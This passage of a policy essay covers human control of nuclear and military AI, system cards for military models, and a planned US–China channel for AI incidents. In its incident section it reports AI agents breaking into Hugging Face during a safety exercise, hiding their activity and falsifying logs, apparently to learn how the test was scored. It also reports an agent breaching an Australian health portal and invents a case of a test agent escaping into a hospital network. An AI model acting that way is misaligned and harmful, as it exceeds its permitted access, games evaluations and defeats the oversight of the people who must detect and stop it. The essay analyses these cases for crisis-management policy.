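By Jensen and colleagues' count, all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Most of these promises would do little about the dangers in the simulations, where the model gives advice and somebody else would launch the weapons.

If a rule only requires a human to order a nuclear launch, a state could automate the job Stanislav Petrov held in 1983 without breaking its promise. Petrov, who disregarded a false alarm that year, had no power to launch anything. His job was to report what the Soviet warning system detected. With software in his place, a leader would still decide whether to launch, but on the basis of a false alarm that nobody had questioned.

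Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, proposes a rule of this narrower kind, under which countries could use AI to find patterns in warning data as long as a human stayed in the loop for the launch itself. He also says that even the United States and China might share an interest in agreements on human involvement in early warning, but does not work out what these would require.

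The wider wording already exists in the "informing and executing" formula that negotiators dropped from the Political Declaration. The formula is a natural candidate for both lists because it applies to a task regardless of which machine performs it, so it could cover a language model as easily as a missile-warning algorithm.

Even this formula leaves a large gap. Suppose a general-purpose model condenses radar tracks, satellite images and intercepted messages into a one-page warning of an attack for a president. An officer reads the page and passes it on. There is a human in the loop, yet nobody has checked whether the attack is real. A useful rule would have to specify what the human does. One version would require a trained officer to compare any warning of a nuclear attack with the original sensor data, without the model's help, before the warning reaches a leader. If a model has drafted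 the response options, the staff would have to say so and add options of their own.

Jensen and colleagues worry that advisory software that readily suggests nuclear threats could make such threats seem more normal. A president who sees a nuclear threat among four options may well assume that experienced officers put it there.

A rival could check very little of this, because the software runs on secret networks. A government could publish the rule and the training its officers receive, and describe in private talks how a warning moves up the chain of command. The two sides could also run an exercise with a simulated false alarm and watch each other's officers handle it. These steps would show that a procedure exists and that people know it, but each side would still have to trust the other to follow it in a real crisis with only minutes to act.

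There are good objections to the wider rule, and the most serious is probably that it takes time. Missiles arrive quickly, and an officer who goes back to the sensor data uses up minutes that the leader needs. But Horowitz points out that AI can also save time. If an algorithm recognises a launch sooner, the leader has longer to think and feels less pressure to strike first on a false warning. This is an argument against banning AI from early warning, which the rule would not do, and the officer could use some of the time saved to check the sensor data.

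People can also trust a machine too little. Horowitz describes a cycle in which users first expect too much of a new technology, then lose faith in it even as it keeps improving, and only later judge it about right. In the middle period, an officer might dismiss a sound algorithm that has correctly identified a false alarm. But Horowitz suggests that a little excess doubt may be useful in missile warning as a hedge against overconfidence, and the rule would build in such doubt.

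The governments that matter most may refuse the wider rule. Among the states with insecure arsenals, Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as the most likely to be tempted by automation. He adds that an autocrat who distrusts his officers may welcome algorithms that leave fewer people between him and the weapons. Such a ruler could sign a launch-only pledge, because he is the human in control, but the wider rule would require him to keep the officers he wants to remove.

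A state can gain from the wider rule even if its rivals reject it, as with the launch pledge. Companies could add a matching term to their contracts, because a ban on automated decisions does not clearly cover a warning summary. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a government will accept such a limit more readily if it sets the limit itself than if a supplier requires it.

### A system card for a model in military use

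The second measure would give other governments information about the model itself. In their *Lawfare* article, Shoker and colleagues propose that countries share the results of red teaming and evaluations of military AI, much as the Cold War powers exchanged data, and use system cards to disclose known weaknesses. Two of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in a role for developers, but their main argument holds up regardless of that interest. After an accident, a government will want to say that its system malfunctioned, and the claim is easier to believe if the government had already disclosed the fault.

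They also argue that test results reveal less than technical documents do. A red-team report describes what a model did when somebody prompted it, and need not reveal how the developer built it. Allies could begin by exchanging results among the states that endorse the Political Declaration, perhaps with help from the public institutes that test advanced models. Later, if trust allowed, countries could also share the prompts. They acknowledge that frontier models are so large that human testers can try only a fraction of what the models might do.

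For military use, the developer and the ministry would each need to write part of the card. The developer can describe the base model and its known faults, but the ministry would have to explain what it changed and whether its copy refuses fewer requests than the public one. If the developer wrote the card alone, readers might mistake the public model's safety results for the military copy's.

The card should also cover the operators, because overreliance depends on both the person and the model. In a fairly simple test, a ministry could give officers 50 invented intelligence reports, each with a summary by the model, and plant serious errors in five of the summaries. It would then count how many of the planted errors the officers accepted and how many correct summaries they rejected. Accepting many of the errors would indicate overreliance, and rejecting many correct summaries would indicate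 too little trust in the model. A control group without the model would show whether it helped.

Jensen and colleagues offer useful habits for the rest of the test record: ask every question several times, shuffle the order of the options, change the countries involved, and report refusals and failures as well as answers. Their scenarios are public, so a foreign researcher could put the same ones to the public version of a model and compare. A ministry might divide the record like this:

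| Subject | What the ministry could publish | What it could keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The base model, and whether the ministry has trained it further | The training data and the networks it runs on |
| Use | Broad tasks, such as summarising reports, and tasks it rules out | Units, locations and operations |
| Overreliance | How it tests officers with planted errors, and the training they must pass | Results on real warning or targeting data |
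| Consistency | How often repeated questions in invented scenarios get the same answer | The instructions and documents that staff give the model |
| Refusals | Whether its copy refuses less than the public model | The particular requests its copy now accepts |
| Known faults | The type of fault, once it has a remedy | The inputs that trigger the fault |

The middle column shows a neighbour whether a language model has any part in the decisions that neighbour fears most, and whether anybody has tested the people who use the model, without revealing to an enemy how well the model finds submarines or how fast it processes images.

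It is harder to decide who should see the detailed scores on overreliance. If a ministry announced that its officers had accepted four out of five planted errors, an enemy would know that false data was worth planting. The ministry could avoid this by publishing the method and the pass mark, and sharing the scores only with governments it trusts. But then the forces with the worst scores, which matter most to their neighbours, would have the strongest reason to withhold them.

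The testing dilemma also applies here, and Horowitz expects Washington to be especially cautious because of its rivalry with China. The easiest measure, in his view, would be a modern version of the permissive action link, but he says it is still unclear how that would work technically. Methods for testing overreliance are fairly close to such a measure because they mostly concern training people. They carry some risk, since officers who know when to doubt a model will also fight better with it, but most governments would probably still rather face a rival whose officers question a false alarm.

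A published fault could also serve as an excuse. A government might sink a rival's patrol ship deliberately, then blame the weakness in its model that it had disclosed a year earlier. The card makes both honest and false explanations more believable, so the victim would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as whether the government stopped using the model afterwards or whether the ship was the one it had most reason to sink.

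## The US–China incident channel of 2026

The question of whether an incident was an accident or an attack now arises outside the military too. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity. The agents were built on OpenAI's models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites both cases to show why Washington and Beijing want a channel for such events. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including the Australian portal, according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times.

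### Why a company's test can look like a state's attack

METR investigated the Hugging Face case and reported in August that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test was scored. A network's defenders could hardly guess this. They see hundreds of coordinated intruders covering their tracks, which until recently suggested an organisation with money, staff and patience, such as a foreign intelligence service.

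The developer may not know what is happening either. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI says it did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have spent a week with evidence pointing towards an American company, while the American government could truthfully have said it knew nothing. That denial alone could not have ruled out a state attack, because a government that had ordered one would have said the same.

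Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. AFP quotes him as saying that a hotline could be a step in the right direction.

### What the two governments agreed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. The proposal left out controls on chip exports, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Five days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and, separately, a "bilateral communication channel" for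 incidents.

China's State Council published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the White House text refers to "super intelligence" (SI), President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that, according to the White House fact sheet, the two leaders had agreed to say SI. Nothing suggests that either government reads the term literally. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a literal reading would exclude an incident in which an ordinary agent broke into a hospital.

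The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. Bessent leads it with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to a statement by China's Ministry of Commerce in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry said the two sides had held a first session during the trade consultations of 20 to 23 September. Some reports called the November round the first, but the White House called it the "next exchange".

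In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the direct channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two governments to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology. He did not say when the channel would open or how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

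The exchange on testing looks feasible if "best practices" means procedures, which rivals can share more safely than the tests themselves. An American official could explain who must approve a model before release without revealing the questions testers ask it. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

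It is uncertain whether the November round took place. The Trump–Xi summit in Shenzhen on 19 November was not a session of the dialogue led by Bessent and He. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, says both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next session, and on 24 November Caixin still described it as upcoming. Both articles describe a future session, so it is safest to treat it as scheduled rather than held.

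Analysts had modest expectations for the dialogue. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, though he still saw some value in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure.

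### Are military systems covered?

The sentences on AI in the September texts neither include nor exclude military systems. Both officials lead their countries' trade talks, which suggests a civilian purpose. The topics Bessent has raised also suggest one. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, they include uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Both topics are on the frontier list.

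The presidents seem to have dealt with military AI separately. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to Reuters' account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of "any military decisions" and later in the interview only of a "major military operation". If an autonomous boat fired a single shot at a coastguard cutter, that would plainly involve a military decision, but few people would call it a major operation.

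No written statement released after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said, more generally, that the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on the same day as Bessent's interview but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do.

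Bessent's version goes well beyond the Biden–Xi statement of 2024, which covered only nuclear launches, but the only evidence for it is one American official's description. Even a firm rule about human involvement would not oblige either country to send an alert when a military system fails. For now, the channel appears to cover companies' models, and a military system would fall under it only if both governments chose to include it.

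### How the channel differs from the earlier designs

The new channel is closer to the 2023 workshop's hotline than to the military-to-military line in the autonomous incidents agreement, but its most likely use is one that neither was designed for.

| | Line between militaries | Hotline for general-purpose models | Channel of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who talks | Officers of the forces involved | Governments, using facts from developers | Not announced; trade officials lead the related dialogue |
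| Typical event | A drone boat comes too close to a foreign ship | A forged message, or an act that may be a person's or a machine's | A company's agent enters a foreign network |
| Rules agreed beforehand | Distances, signals and manoeuvres | Each side may explain what it would not tolerate | None announced |
| What the other side can check | Position and movement, by radar | Very little without access to the model | Its own network records, and whether the intrusion stops |

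The 2023 workshop left cyber risks to other forums, yet a break-in by an AI agent is a cyber incident. A victim who is warned of a break-in can check at least part of the warning, because the intruder leaves traces in the victim's own systems. This makes the warning easier to check than one about what a model might be able to do.

The channel's place among the trade talks is more worrying. The two navies kept their 1972 agreement at some distance from politics, but trade is close to the centre of US–China politics. Either government might suspend the AI talks to protest against a tariff or a chip rule. In the one small test so far, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The two presidents met three days later anyway, and Xi called for more coordination on AI safety.

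### What should trigger a warning

Stephen Wu, an investor whom AFP quoted before the Shenzhen summit, asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash. Three analysts who spoke to VOA gave partial answers.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

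Triolo's trigger is the easiest to apply because a company can establish that its agent entered a computer without permission before anyone knows how much harm it did. Both the Hugging Face and the Australian cases would have met it if the victims had been Chinese. The drawback is that if agents often enter systems without permission, officials may receive so many alerts that they stop reading them closely. Chan's trigger avoids this problem, but by the time a hospital has shut down, the victim already knows something is wrong and mainly needs to know who caused it.

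Sisson's distinction is useful for deciding what to do next, but it would make a poor threshold for reporting, because it may not be known at first whether an event was an accident. A government will not report its own deliberate attack, but it might report one by criminals on its territory, which would be a reason to include deliberate attacks in the channel.

The two governments could use Triolo's threshold for messages between technical staff and Chan's for messages to senior officials. A brief intrusion into a shop's website would then lead to a short technical notice, while one that stopped a hospital from treating patients would be reported to a minister. Sisson adds that both countries' leaders should quickly be told of an incident affecting nuclear command and control, or infrastructure of similar importance.

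### Companies must report to their own governments first

The US and Chinese governments cannot warn each other about incidents they have not heard of. Triolo therefore says that both would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on when to notify each other. He expects the work to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies.

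A reporting duty is a form of regulation, which Trump has been wary of. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead in AI. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported, but he also said the technology needed watching. A duty to report serious intrusions would be milder than limits on what companies may build, and the administration's own channel will be of little use without it.

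Companies may delay reporting an incident because a report may lead to a lawsuit, a criminal inquiry or a fall in the share price. The Frontier Model Forum has also warned that legal duties can make companies share less with one another. A government could reduce the problem by asking for very little in the first report. To stop an intrusion, officials need to know when it began, which networks the agent entered and whether the agent is still running, but they can wait for an explanation of why it happened.

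Companies will also want to know what their government passes on. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful at times of high tension, but that its durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. An alert that described exactly how an agent got in would show a rival what American models can do, and might reveal a weakness in software that both countries use. The first alert could leave out those details.

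### An invented case: the hospital

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there is a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. The following case is invented, and the countries in it could swap roles.

At 2 a.m. Beijing time on a Monday, a hospital in a Chinese city loses access to its patient records. Doctors switch to paper and ambulances go elsewhere. An AI agent being tested by an American company has left its test environment and entered the hospital's network. The hospital is the first to notice. It calls in the national cyber emergency team, which traces the intrusion to servers in the United States by Monday afternoon.

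Nobody at the company in California notices until Tuesday morning, Beijing time, when an engineer sees unexpected network traffic and stops the agent. If American law required a report within six hours of the first suspicion, the company would have to tell a government office by Tuesday afternoon. Under Triolo's threshold, the office would warn Beijing as soon as it knew that the agent had entered a computer in China. Under Chan's, it would first have to find out that the computer belonged to a hospital and that the damage was serious, which might take another day.

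Either way, the warning arrives more than 30 hours after the hospital lost its records. The delay would be shorter if the Chinese team could use the channel to ask a question on Monday afternoon. The American office could then ask every major developer whether it had agents running, and one of them might find the cause that evening. Bessent has described the channel as a way to send alerts, but it should also carry questions, because the victim may well be the first to notice an incident.

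Beijing now has to decide whether to believe that this was an accident. Several kinds of evidence would help:

- The company's record of what the agent did should match the times in the hospital's own records.
- If the agent also entered a bakery chain and a university that night, it was probably not after anything in particular. An agent that entered only hospitals near naval bases would look much more suspicious.
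- Washington could announce the minute at which the company will shut down every remaining copy. The hospital could see whether the intrusion stopped then.
- A warning that arrives before Beijing has asked is more believable than one that follows an accusation, because it gives up the option of denying everything.

None of this proves that an attack was an accident. The agents that entered Hugging Face tried to falsify logs, according to Reuters' account in VOA, so a company could pass on a false record in good faith. Records from the firm that rents out the servers would be a useful second source. A shutdown on time shows that somebody in the United States controls the agent, but that would also be true in a deliberate attack. An intelligence service could disguise an operation as a company's failed test, but it would need the company's help or access to its systems, and it would gain little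 by attacking a hospital and then admitting that the attack came from the United States.

### The same agent in a military warning network

If the agent instead enters a network that China's armed forces use to detect missiles, the company, the test and the mistake are the same, but most of the later steps change.

| Step | Hospital | Military warning network |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects it | Hospital staff, because their systems stop working | Military staff, who may keep the intrusion secret |
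| Who must report | The company, to a civilian office | The company, though it may not know whose network this is |
| When to tell the other government | Within hours of the company's report | At once, even if the facts are incomplete |
| Who talks | Technical staff, then a minister | Military commanders and national leaders |
| How to tell accident from attack | Compare records | Watch what the other side's forces are doing |

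An attacker planning to launch missiles would have good reason to disable the warning network first, so Chinese officers might take the intrusion for the opening of a war. During a crisis over Taiwan, they might have only minutes to decide whether to raise the alert, so a six-hour reporting deadline would be far too long.

Both sides might also want to keep an intrusion secret. China would not want to admit that an intruder had entered the network, since that would show the Americans that it was vulnerable, so it might move its forces without sending a question. A US intelligence agency that heard of the company's report might prefer to keep quiet and study the access. Washington would need a standing rule that such reports go directly to the White House and the Pentagon, and that nobody may withhold the warning to exploit the intrusion.

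The first message would have to be short. It could say that a company's agent had entered what might be a Chinese military network, that the company was stopping it, and that American forces had received no unusual orders. Neither military would share network records to prove this. China would have to judge the message largely by what it could observe independently, such as whether bombers had left their bases or warships had changed course. The older military measures make these signs easier to read. China would find it hard to believe an American president who had just ordered a large exercise nearby, unless Washington had given notice of the exercise beforehand.

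If the agent belonged to the Pentagon rather than a company, the reporting system that Triolo describes might not apply. The armed forces would have to report on themselves, and a rival would have even less reason to believe that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

### The call that China refused in 2023

An incident channel is useful only if the other side answers. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off the coast of South Carolina. Washington said it was a surveillance balloon, and Beijing said it was a civilian airship that had drifted off course. According to the Pentagon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, soon afterwards, and China declined. The Chinese defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

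The case resembles the hospital example because one country said that a civilian object had strayed by accident and the other did not believe it. The two militaries already had ways to reach each other, so another phone line would not have helped. Doshi had found the same pattern in earlier crises.

There are some reasons to expect the new channel to work better. A written alert only has to be read, so it doesn't depend on a minister being willing to talk, as a call does. The recipient also has something to gain, because a hospital that is still under attack needs to know how to stop it, whereas China could achieve little by taking Austin's call after the balloon was down. And a caller who says "this was our company's fault" is easier to listen to than one who has just used force.

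These reasons apply mainly to warnings. They are much weaker when the victim calls to ask a question, because a government that is embarrassed or still checking may prefer not to answer. They are also weaker when the target is military. Bessent's and He's officials, who have an interest in keeping the trade talks going, could handle the hospital case themselves. A message about the warning network would have to reach the institution that turned down the call in 2023 within minutes.

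The governments could test the channel before a crisis. Each side's duty office could send a routine message every week and require a reply within a fixed time. China's military command and the Pentagon could take part in some of the tests. A missed reply in a quiet week would be an early sign of trouble. The channel would face a harder test after a new chip rule or a collision at sea, when either side might stop replying.
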